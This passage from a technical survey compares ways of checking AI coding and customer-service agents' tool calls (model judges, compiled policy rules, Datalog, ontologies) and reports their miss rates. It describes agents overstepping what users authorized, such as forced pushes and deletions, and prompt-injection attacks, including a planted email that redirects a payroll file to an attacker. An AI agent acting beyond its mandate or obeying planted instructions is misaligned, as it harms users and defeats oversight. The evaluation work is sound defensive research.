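The second stage reviews only the calls that the first has flagged, so it can release those calls but can't catch any that the first stage missed. It released about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. This is a good trade-off if false alarms are common and a missed action is rarely a disaster. An administrator of a production database might prefer the first stage alone.

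The 17% miss rate corresponds to nine misses. With only 52 cases, its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 are also all actions that somebody noticed, and unnoticed actions may be harder for a judge to catch too. Since 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, Anthropic may have averaged several runs. If so, the judge didn't always reach the same verdict on the same action.

To estimate how many of the blocks are false alarms, suppose that 50 of 10,000 calls are dangerous and that the rates for both stages apply:

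dangerous calls blocked: 50 × 0.83 ≈ 42

harmless calls blocked: 9,950 × 0.004 ≈ 40

If 50 of 10,000 tool calls were dangerous, a number chosen only for illustration, the full system would block 82 calls, about half of them harmless. It would let eight or nine dangerous calls run. The first stage alone would block 47 dangerous calls and 846 harmless ones. If only five of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, the full system would block about ten harmless calls for every dangerous one.

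### Comparisons with human approval

Anthropic published further evidence in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on several plans. It ran or commissioned all of these tests of its own product.

In one study, a research vendor had 1,053 paid software testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the judge blocked 937 (89%). The judge blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they rejected. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

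This is good evidence that people stop reading prompts. The exact gap is less reliable, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate from the study for either side. In March, Anthropic had written that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

A second comparison used real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm, meaning harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, appeared without an explicit request from the user in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

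These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily, auto mode's share would fall even if the mode were no safer. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have had riskier work. The result agrees with the testers' study but would be weak evidence on its own.

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the judge more information about the environment it was protecting. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the revised judge caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, although those figures include the attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic.

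Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested resistance to prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the test can hardly measure what the judge contributes. Willison (2026) would like to believe the result but asks for more independent confirmation. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher later reported a successful attack, and Anthropic described auto mode as a best-effort measure without a security guarantee.

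### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex also has a model judge, called Auto-review, but uses it less often. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, and only actions that need to leave it go to Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

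The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved themselves. Some of the remaining 0.9% may not be false positives, because users may have approved them carelessly and the reviewer may have been right to refuse. On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attempts in three categories. The 99.3% figure drops to 90.2% when further categories, such as destructive deletions, are included. Trębacz and colleagues think most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

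These figures also come from the product's developer. Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but the two rates are not directly comparable because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. Trajectory Labs tested both products with the same attacks, of which 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review and 19.03% without it. OpenAI had released a new version by the time Anthropic published the results.

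OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that the Codex reviewer gets tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, and can occasionally make read-only checks of its own. This gives it more facts than Anthropic's judge, but also more text that an attacker might have written. Trębacz and colleagues found in their own testing that the reviewer sometimes approved commands it shouldn't have, and they don't expect systems of this kind to offer deterministic guarantees.

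### Independent tests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope wasn't. Their 128 prompts for system administration tasks led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorization (95% interval, 73.8% to 87.4%).

Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode approves without consulting the judge. Among the 160 actions the judge reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of task. Their explanation is fair, since they deliberately chose ambiguous requests and Anthropic tuned its judge on cases from its own use. An administrator should expect results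 between the two, closer to the worse one if people at the company give vague instructions.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on commands whose text doesn't reveal their effect. In its example, a user asks an agent to remove build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. A file in the project determines what `clean` deletes. In one project it removes only build files, while in another it also removes the source code and its history.

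Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with a harmful tool of this kind and paired each with a task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the agent. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, the rates were 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no check.

However, the tests used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge and another company's model as the agent, so the results apply to auto mode's design with substituted models, not to the product Anthropic ships. The runs without a check also used different software around the agent, so small differences from those runs mean little. A better judge model would still have the same difficulty with the twins, because it would receive the same text for both.

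### Mistaking a related request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the judge correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a forced push or a deletion, but mistook something the user had said for permission. In some cases the user had asked for a clean-up without mentioning a forced push, and in others the user had approved a similar action earlier.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) defines the *effective mandate* as "the scope of action a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorized". A judge has to infer this scope because people rarely list what is off-limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that writing the permitted scope into a test prompt changes the test, because the agent can then match its actions to the text instead of inferring the boundary.

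Anthropic's remedy deliberately uses that effect. Many built-in soft denials now specify what the user must name in a message before the judge may lift them. For a forced push, the user must name the operation and its target, so "you can force-push" isn't enough without the branch. An approval covers only one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again.

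This makes consent more predictable but leads to extra blocks. A developer who thinks the permission was obvious has to spell it out, perhaps several times a day. Anthropic wrote in March that it had tried changing the judge's instructions to fix consent errors and had found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its August results don't count these errors separately, so they don't show whether the stricter wording did better.

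Prohibitions stated in conversation have a different weakness. If the user writes "don't push until I review", the judge should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and if that removes the message, the restriction no longer applies. An exact deny or ask rule avoids this, but the user has to think to write one.

### Lacking facts about the target

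The judge can't determine whether a repository is public from the command `git push origin main`, or who owns an address from the name `hub-2`. Administrators can supply these facts in the `environment` list. Anthropic's judge treats every unlisted destination as external, so an incomplete list mostly causes false alarms. An outdated list is more dangerous, because the judge will still treat a service as trusted after the company has stopped using it.

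The host can also look up particular facts itself. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now runs `git status` and gives the judge the result. Anthropic announced in August that the judge also checks whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted repository. According to its documentation, however, the judge assumes a repository is private unless the address, the name or something else it can read indicates otherwise. Each lookup takes little computation, but a programmer has to anticipate the need for it, much as KAoS's programmers did when they wrote enforcers.

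*ToolFence* gives its judge a label for each argument that shows whether the value came from the user, a named tool or the model. With such labels, the judge could have learned that the job number for "cancel my job" came from a cluster query, without reading the query's output, which might be hostile. However, the host must track every value to produce the labels, and a label can't confirm that the agent picked the right job.

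Wu and colleagues propose a more general remedy called Caper. It runs each shell command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files the command changed, which credentials it read and which connections it attempted. A model judge reads a short report of these effects. If the judge allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state.

On the tasks with twins, giving the same judge the report cut the share of harmless twins it blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 17.6% to 7.8%. When the model instead had to predict the effects from the command and the files the command used, only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but it again blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Observing the effects mainly helped the judge clear harmless commands.

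Caper added only about 0.5 seconds for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one, on top of the judge's median decision time of 3.2 seconds. Its main limitation is that it has to cut the command off from the network, because it can't undo an email or a transfer. It also covers only shell commands. It would suit `tidy.py` if the script worked on local files, but it couldn't test the export. Wu and colleagues built both Caper and the tasks with twins, which contain the kind of harm Caper should catch. Neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to Caper.

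### Verdicts that change with the model

A model judge's verdicts can change when its supplier changes the model, whereas an allowlist that permits `npm test` will keep permitting it unless somebody changes the matching software. Auto mode's judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and by default on Claude Sonnet 5 in November, so the March results don't measure the current judge.

The choice of judge model can matter a great deal. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper a weaker judge, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 33.3%, even though the judge received the same kind of report. Suppliers normally replace a model with a better one, but even a judge that is better on average can reverse a verdict that someone relied on.

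Suppliers also revise the policy. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quotes a default rule from March that blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch. Anthropic has since changed the default to allow them. The command `git push origin main` can therefore get a different verdict later, even if the company using Claude Code has changed nothing. Willison objects more broadly that AI-based protections are non-deterministic by nature, and he prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections deterministically.

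A company can reduce the variation by fixing the model. Claude Code now lets users choose the judge's model by its full identifier. In many sessions, however, Anthropic's server reviews the actions, and the chosen model handles only the calls that the server doesn't review. Users who want the same judge throughout also have to turn off server review. A company that fixes the model also goes without the improvements in later models, at least until someone has tested them.

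The sensible precaution is to keep a set of past calls with their correct verdicts and test each new model or policy on them before adopting it. Somebody has to collect and label those calls, and even a fairly large set will provide little evidence about rare dangerous actions, as Anthropic's 52 cases illustrate.

### Conflicts that nobody finds in advance

The conflict test in KAoS needs formally defined classes, which a prose policy lacks. The fixed order of the lists only determines which entry takes precedence when a call matches more than one.

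Suppose the support company has a soft denial against sending customer records outside, and the colleague adds an `allow` entry for sending billing records to the accountant. The exception overrides the denial, so the records leave the company. A hard denial would block the transfer, provided the judge detected that billing records contain customer records. Either way, nobody learns of the conflict when the colleague saves the new entry.

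Claude Code has a command, `claude auto-mode critique`, that uses a model to review custom rules. It flags entries that are ambiguous, redundant or likely to cause false alarms. It might well flag the problem with the billing records, since a language model can draw on what bills usually contain without being given an axiom. The result is still a model's opinion about the wording, so a clean review doesn't prove that the rules are free of conflicts. A person has to check each warning, and prepared test calls reveal only the conflicts that their author thought of.

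### The four calls

If the company has an exact allow rule for `get_customer`, the lookup runs without going to the judge. Otherwise the judge receives a request for one customer's record and will probably allow it, because the user asked about that customer. If the tool later started forwarding data, the judge would still receive the same tool name and argument.

The judge does better on the export than an allowlist that covers all the supplier's tools, and it doesn't need a rule about `ledger_sync`. The arguments indicate that all segments are going to `hub-2`, which isn't on the list of trusted destinations, and Anthropic's built-in policy forbids sending sensitive data to external addresses. If the judge infers that the segments contain customer records, it should block the call. Codex might never consult its reviewer, because the supplier's labels can exempt the tool from approval.

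The judge has an advantage over every method that examines one call at a time, because it may also see the earlier tool call in which the agent wrote `tidy.py`. The policy tells the judge to evaluate the contents of a file that the agent writes and then runs, so the judge has a good chance of blocking the script if it plainly empties the customer table. But if the script was already in the project when the session began, the judge sees only its name. Codex would run the script in its sandbox without a review, but the default sandbox has no network access, so the script couldn't reach a customer database on another machine.

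Auto mode lets the agent push to the project's own repository by default. The judge should still block the push if its input shows that the changes contain personal data and that the repository is public. But a developer may have left customer records in the test data months ago. Nothing in the user's messages or the agent's calls would mention those records, so the judge would probably allow the push.

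## Written policies compiled into fixed checks

With a compiled check, a language model interprets the written policy once, before deployment, and turns it into rules that ordinary code can apply. A model judge interprets the policy again on every call, which takes time and may produce different verdicts on the same call. Under compiled rules, the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same verdict, and an administrator can read the rules before any agent runs under them. However, a mistake in the translation affects every call. Zhou and Zhang add that such rules can express only what their conditions and observations allow.

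### From a sentence to a rule

NOMOS, a compiler built by a company called Corners, turns policy sentences into rules with five parts:

r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

The rule applies to the tools it lists by name. Its predicate is a named condition that code can evaluate as true or false, and its clause is the original policy sentence, kept so that a person can compare it with the predicate. A *forbidden* rule blocks its tools while the predicate is true, and a *precondition* blocks them until it is true. If the information needed to evaluate the predicate is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a forbidden rule allows it.

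One airline policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". NOMOS turns it into a forbidden rule with the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy`, guarding the tool `update_reservation_flights`. *NOMOS* describes four passes:

1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses, without using a model.
2. EXTRACT has a language model propose candidate rules. The model can only say "block when" followed by a condition from a fixed list, and code then works out the rule's type. When the developers let the model write rules freely, some of them blocked exactly what the policy permitted. This pass runs five times, and a rule needs a majority to survive.
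3. RESOLVE compares each candidate with the available tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects candidates that couldn't work.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules and a report of every repair and rejection.

People first have to write the list of conditions. For three customer-service domains, the list has 34 predicates, each with code to evaluate it, the names of any tools that can lift the block, and the arguments it reads. People therefore still do much of the grounding by hand, and the model only connects the policy's clauses to conditions and tools they have already described.

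### Translations that cannot work

The developers tested NOMOS on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations with a written policy for each domain. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by looking up a user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools, one for email addresses and one for names with zip codes. Because the agent had no other way to authenticate anyone, it could never have used any tool.

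A shop assistant who is told to check a customer's identity before doing anything understands that the check itself is exempt. RESOLVE finds the problem without understanding the sentence. If T is the set of tools that the rule guards and E is the set of tools that can lift the block, the repaired rule guards

T′ = T \ E

which means all the tools in T except those in E. If E lists tools but the domain has none of them, nothing could ever lift the block, and the compiler rejects the rule. Five airline candidates failed this test. The model had, for example, proposed an authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tool.

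Other candidates required the customer's confirmation before read-only calls, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status. Some referred to an argument that their tool didn't have, and some applied to "all tools" in a way the compiler couldn't narrow down.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Rejected as defective | 24 | 2 |
| Rejected for lack of a majority | 3 | 1 |
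| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules in force | 10 | 5 |

The model read each policy five times and kept proposing the same rules, which is the main reason only 10 of 79 airline candidates and 5 of 53 retail candidates became separate rules. The share of defective candidates is more informative. RESOLVE found structural defects in 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones, including candidates it could repair.

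The developers also switched the checks off, using separate sets of candidates. Eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules that the compiler then produced could never function. With the checks on, every rule could function. The checks were still needed when the developers used a more capable frontier model as the extractor, because it produced an authentication rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

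The checks test for most faults one rule at a time. Two rules can still deadlock if each blocks the tool that would lift the other, and NOMOS loads a file containing such a pair without reporting the problem.

### Rules that work but forbid the wrong thing

A telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send them. The rule was structurally sound, so it passed every check in RESOLVE.

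To find such errors, NOMOS applies the rules to recorded conversations in which the agent worked without them, and counts how many calls each rule would have blocked in the successful ones. The telecom rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests, above the 90% threshold at which NOMOS warns the administrator. The test doesn't need a model, but it needs recorded conversations, which a company with a new agent won't have.

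It also misses subtler errors, including one in the basic economy rule. The airline's policy lets a customer with a basic economy ticket upgrade the cabin as long as the flights stay the same. Cabin changes and flight changes both go through `update_reservation_flights`, so the rule blocks both. In the sample that the developers reviewed, the rule refused 15 attempts, all to change only the cabin, and at least four of the refusals were wrong. The hand-written rules that the developers used as an independent check contain the same mistake. Comparing two sets of rules can therefore miss an error, because both authors can overlook the same exception.

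### What counts as a fact at run time

Before each call, NOMOS's gate evaluates the rules against a store of facts, which come only from the fields of real tool results and from the user's messages. If a planted instruction persuades the agent that the user has approved a transfer, the store won't change even if the agent repeats the claim.

A confirmation is valid for one attempt. In one test, a customer confirmed a booking, the booking tool returned a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking. The gate blocked the second attempt, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. This rule is strict, but an agent that retries without asking might change the details and book something the customer never approved.

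Some of the code that turns messages into facts is crude. The banking rules require the user to have requested the change. For most changes, the gate treats this requirement as met if the user's messages contain a verb such as "update" or "pay". This check is perfectly predictable, but it establishes only that the user wanted some change, not which one.

### Fewer violations and fewer actions

The developers counted violations by applying their hand-written rules to the recorded calls. In the airline domain, the share of the agent's state-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) without the gate to 2.6% (3 of 116) with it. In retail, it fell from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582).

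The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the gate, which refused another 226 attempts. The share of tasks completed still rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though the 95% interval for the difference (−1.2 to +18.0 percentage points) includes zero. The estimated chance of completing the same task three times in a row rose more clearly, from 23.0% to 37.0%. In retail, neither the number of changes nor the share of tasks completed fell much.

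However, the airline tasks seem to reward inaction, which favors a gate that blocks a lot. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the gate allowed only 28 changes in 250 conversations, yet the agent completed 117 tasks. It must have completed at least 89 of them without changing anything, presumably because the right response was to refuse the customer's request.

The size of the reduction also depends on how one reads the policy. The policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a change, and the gate requires a separate "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rate without the gate is 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, and the gate reduces these to 2.6% and 5.3%. That is still a large improvement, but roughly half of the original violations depended on a disputed reading. Compiling a policy fixes one reading for everybody, so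 it is worth asking whoever wrote it what they meant.

Clauses that the compiler misses are harder to notice. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses for which NOMOS had no rule. One limits where refunds may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. The developers' checker had also missed some of these violations at first. They discovered this by having another language model review a sample of calls, and fixing the checker raised the measured violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%. NOMOS had extracted candidate rules from only six of the eight sections in the airline policy and eight of the twelve in the retail policy.

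### The price of asking a model each time

PolicyGuard also compiles a policy in advance into a checklist for each tool, but a language model does the checking, reading the whole conversation before each state-changing call. NOMOS reimplements PolicyGuard and runs it on the airline tasks.

It made 347 model calls in 250 conversations. The average conversation took 37.1 seconds, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with the gate. Without any check, the average was 20.1 seconds. The gate took about three millionths of a second per decision.

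Agents completed 47.2% of tasks with the slower judge, about the same as the 47.6% with the gate. The rate of completing the same task five times in a row was 38.0% with the judge and 32.0% with the gate, a difference within the margin of error. When the developers used a smaller local model as the judge, that rate fell to 16.0%. These results suggest that the gate is fast and doesn't depend on a good model at run time, but not that it makes better decisions. They also come from the gate's developers, who keep its code private but have published every rule they tested.

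### A recipient the user never named

Progent's policies come from the user's request, while NOMOS compiles a standing policy for all requests. The developers compared the two on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the same small open model to run the agent and to write Progent's policies. AgentDojo has no written policy, so they wrote a page of rules and revised it once after it interfered with legitimate tasks.

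| | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Sixteen attacks succeeded against Progent. Nine were on a task where the user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month", three were on a task where the user asks it to pay the bill in a particular file, and four were on refunds. None of these requests contains the recipient's account number. A policy derived from the request can permit a payment but has no basis for restricting who receives the money, so it allows a payment to the attacker's account.

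NOMOS's rule permits payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's transaction history. It covers both the vague request and the precise one, and it blocked every payment to the attacker. But the correct account number for the bill appears only in the file, so the rule also blocked the legitimate payment, and NOMOS was secure on that task because it didn't pay the bill.

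Without attacks, the difference between the two systems is not statistically significant, because there are only 16 tasks. The developers tested only Progent's automatic version, because its public code includes no hand-written policies.

The 0.0% also makes the defense look slightly better than it is. In eight of the 288 attacks, the planted text led the agent to make a payment the user never asked for, but to somebody already in the history. With Llama as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks. The benchmark doesn't count these payments as successes for the attacker. A real attacker might also send the user a small sum first to appear in the history as a known contact, which AgentDojo's attackers can't do.

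### Legitimate tasks that look like attacks

NOMOS interfered with legitimate work much more in some of AgentDojo's four domains than in others. When there were no attacks, it reduced the share of tasks completed from 75.0% to 70.0% for travel, from 87.5% to 65.0% for office work, and from 90.5% to 14.3% for Slack.

In the Slack tasks, a user might ask for a summary of an article that Bob posted. The agent has to find the link in Bob's message and open it, which is also what it would do if it were following an instruction planted in the message. A rule that allows only addresses named by the user can't distinguish the two cases. Such a rule is practical if users normally say whom to pay or what to book, but it leaves very little that an assistant can do when its job is to act on what it reads.

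Earlier sets of rules for Slack and office work had interfered less, partly because some of the rules never took effect. The predicate for unknown recipients read an argument named `recipient`, but the argument in the office email tool is named `recipients`. Since a rule that forbids an action lets a call through when information is missing, the rule on sending email never blocked a message. Five of the six rule-tool pairs in that domain were inactive for this reason, and 7.3% of attacks succeeded through a call that the gate had allowed.

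The developers then added a check that compares the arguments a predicate reads with those a tool accepts. On Slack, where nothing else changed, the resulting repair reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 57.1% to the 14.3% above.

### Datalog rules over effects and influences

The system by Palumbo and colleagues, called FORGE, uses rules in Datalog, a relative of Prolog in which every query finishes on a finite set of facts. One rule is

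Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

The rule blocks an action that sends something outside, has been influenced by untrusted input and carries sensitive information. The first condition, `ExternalSend`, is an action class like those in KAoS, so somebody has to decide which tools belong to it.

The other two conditions use FORGE's record of what may have influenced each event. A further rule marks an event as tainted if it depends on a tainted event, so an email is tainted if the agent wrote it after reading a hostile document, however many steps came between. FORGE assumes that everything in the model's conversation history may have influenced its next message, so it sometimes records an influence that didn't exist.

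A policy's author can write the Datalog directly or have a language model translate it. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the translation has no formal guarantee. They check whether each requirement has at least one rule and whether each rule has a basis in the policy's text. An administrator can also search the rules for contradictions before deployment, though the search may be incomplete if the rules are recursive. *NOMOS* notes that Palumbo and colleagues don't report how often these checks find defects, so there is no figure to compare with its own 37% and 13%.

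FORGE's rules for τ²-bench are more detailed than NOMOS's. Its basic economy rule checks whether the flights are changing, so it permits the cabin upgrade that NOMOS blocks. Its authentication rule exempts the tools that authenticate customers. This precision comes from richer predicates, some of which require a good deal of interpretation at run time. For instance, the rule against adding unwanted checked bags uses a predicate called `UserRequestedBags`, so something has to decide whether a remark about a suitcase is a request to check one. FORGE lets its predicates call a classifier, in which case the Datalog is still deterministic but the facts it receives may not be.

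FORGE guarantees that an action denied by the rules never runs, but only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and the facts it relies on are correct. The policy's author remains responsible for whether the rules express what was meant.

With three frontier models as agents, FORGE raised the average share of airline tasks completed from 74.7% to 81.5%, and of retail tasks from 86.3% to 87.4%. It blocked 93 calls in 600 airline conversations, while NOMOS blocked 226 in 250. The two systems' rules differ, but stronger models probably also break fewer rules. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond.

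On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues used a rule much like NOMOS's. Once untrusted content has influenced the agent, the agent may send things only to destinations that come from the user or another trusted source. They also blocked calls with a missing destination, which closed the gap that had made some of NOMOS's rules inactive. With GPT-4o and a prompt that repeats the user's request, the rules reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. As with NOMOS, they also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed, in this case from 83.7% to 62.5%.

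### A model that only fills in a form

NOMOS's gate doesn't use a model at run time, so its predicates can't rely on one to interpret a conversation. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does use a model at run time but restricts its output. For each tool call, the system fills in a record with a fixed set of fields, and fixed rules then evaluate the record.

Code fills in most of the fields, such as whether the tool sends data out or deletes something. The model fills in those that require reading. For example, it classifies the source of an argument as the user's request, a trusted document, planted content, the model's own invention, or one of a few other values. The model never decides whether the call may run. A planted instruction might still cause it to choose the wrong value, but can't make it add an exception to the rules.

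Before deployment, another model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and examples of attacks. Z3, an SMT solver like the one in Progent, then looks for a counterexample to each of a set of safety requirements:

∃ r, v: r ∈ R ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Here R is the set of possible records, and P(r, v) means that the rules give record r the verdict v. A is the requirement, for instance that the agent must not send data out because of planted instructions. If Z3 finds such an r and v, the rules have a gap and the model revises them. If Z3 proves that no such pair exists for any requirement, an administrator reviews the rules and puts them into use.

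This check covers every possible record, so it is much stronger than trying examples. But it assumes the record is true. If the model classifies the attacker's address as one the user supplied, the verified rules will treat it as the user's. The administrator has reviewed the rules and Z3 has checked them, but nobody reviews the model's classifications at run time. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the model fills in a field incorrectly, which is the figure an administrator would most need.

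The results are good for familiar kinds of attack. On the half of AgentDojo's attacks reserved for testing, no attack succeeded with any of four agent models. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 87.8% to 75.5%. With Progent, the same model completed 81.6% of legitimate tasks, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded.

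Zhang and colleagues then tested the rules the model had written for AgentDojo on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more changeable tasks. The rules blocked every attack, but the agent completed only 10.0% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 60.0% under rules written for AgentDyn and 76.7% with no rules. Many of the rules are specific, such as one against checking a bank balance before a payment if the task doesn't call for it. A company that keeps adding tools would have to keep repeating the preparation, including the administrator's review.

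### The four calls

None of the compiled rules would block the lookup, even if `get_customer` started forwarding data.

The export runs under NOMOS because its rules list tools by name and the company compiled them before `ledger_sync` was added. Recompiling takes only 40 model calls for the airline policy, but someone must first write a predicate that reads the `target` argument and detects destinations outside the company, and supply a list of the company's own addresses. ActGov might well block the export without these changes because, like a tool filter, it limits each task to the tools the task needs.

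FORGE could block `ledger_sync` by default until somebody classified it. Even if the company then assigned it to `ExternalSend`, the rule about secrets might miss the export, because the tool reads the customer database directly. The records never pass through the agent's conversation, so no earlier event marks the call as carrying them. The company would also have to record that the tool has access to customer data.

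No predicate can reliably determine from `python tidy.py` what the script will do, but a rule can require a person or tool to inspect the script first. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE this way with the coding agent in VS Code, blocking `git push` until static analysis and secret-scanning tools had checked every recent edit. The company could likewise require a scan of any script the agent has edited before the agent runs it. The rule would reliably ensure that the scan came first, but the scanner would still have to recognise any deletion in the script.

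The same rule suits the push even better, provided the company adds a scanner that recognises customer records. The scanner would have to check everything the push will publish, because the records a developer left in the test data months ago aren't among the agent's recent edits.

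## Ontologies applied to language-model tool calls

Unlike NOMOS's rules, which list tools by name, a rule over action classes can cover a tool the company installs later, once a person or program has assigned the tool's calls to the right class. SecureGARD, which Xiong and colleagues describe in a preprint of November 2026, applies this idea to language-model agents. It translates each tool call into an action class and uses an ontology to decide whether the call may run.

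### From a tool call to a verdict

SecureGARD first maps a tool call to an action class with its effects, argument roles and context. Two email tools with different names and arguments should both map to `SendEmailAction`, so one rule can cover both.

The ontology has two parts. The *TBox* holds general rules about actions and states, which stay the same for every task. The *ABox* holds verified facts about the current task, such as that a particular address belongs to Dora. The rules use four relations between an action class a and a state class s:

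| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| requires(a, s) | s must hold before a can run |
| establishes(a, s) | a makes s true if it succeeds |
| invalidates(a, s) | a makes s false or unusable if it succeeds |
| observes(a, s) | the result of a can reveal whether s holds |

A rule about an action class also applies to its subclasses, as in KAoS.

SecureGARD also has an *execution boundary*, and any action outside it is *forbidden*. The boundary depends on the user's request, the tools' capabilities and the origin of the argument values. One fixed axiom forbids any action that changes something unless the action serves the user's original goal or an approved revision of the plan.

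For an action x inside the boundary, the missing requirements are

M = Req(x) \ State(A)

where Req(x) is the set of states that x requires and State(A) is the set of states that the ABox records as verified. If M is empty, the action is *ready* and runs. Otherwise it is *waiting*, and the agent can try to establish or check the missing state with another tool call, which has to pass the same checks.

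After a successful action, the ABox changes from A to

A′ = (A \ Inv(x)) ∪ Est(x) ∪ Obs(x, o)

Inv(x) and Est(x) are the states that x invalidates and establishes according to the TBox. Obs(x, o) contains the facts that the tool's structured result o confirms. Neither the agent's own claims nor free text in a document can add a fact, but an incorrect axiom can. If the TBox wrongly states that an action establishes some state, the ABox will contain a false fact as soon as that action succeeds. Rei's engine had the same weakness because it also took an action's effects from the action's description.

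### Sending a payroll file to Dora

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send `payroll.pdf` to Dora. An attacker has planted an email that gives the attacker's own address as Dora's and claims that it is already verified.

1. The agent believes the email and requests to send the file to that address. SecureGARD grounds the call as `SendEmailAction`.
2. This class requires the state `VerifiedRecipient`, here for Dora and the proposed address. The ABox has no such fact and the email's claim can't add one, so the call is waiting.
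3. SecureGARD stores the call along with its missing requirement. According to the `observes` relation, a contact lookup could settle the question, so the agent looks up Dora.
4. The lookup passes the same checks and returns a different address.
5. SecureGARD evaluates the original call again. The recipient now conflicts with a verified fact, so the call is forbidden.

The waiting verdict is an improvement on KAoS. When a fact is missing, SecureGARD treats it as something the agent can find out, whereas a KAoS guard would apply the domain's default.

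The example works because the contact list has Dora's real address and the attacker can't edit it. If Dora weren't on the list, a legitimate email to her would have to wait too.

### An unexplained grounding module

All these steps depend on grounding the call correctly. If SecureGARD classified the tool `share_file` as read-only, the rule about verified recipients wouldn't apply, and the payroll file could go to the attacker. Xiong and colleagues mention a "grounding module" but don't explain how it works, say whether it uses a language model, or report its error rate.

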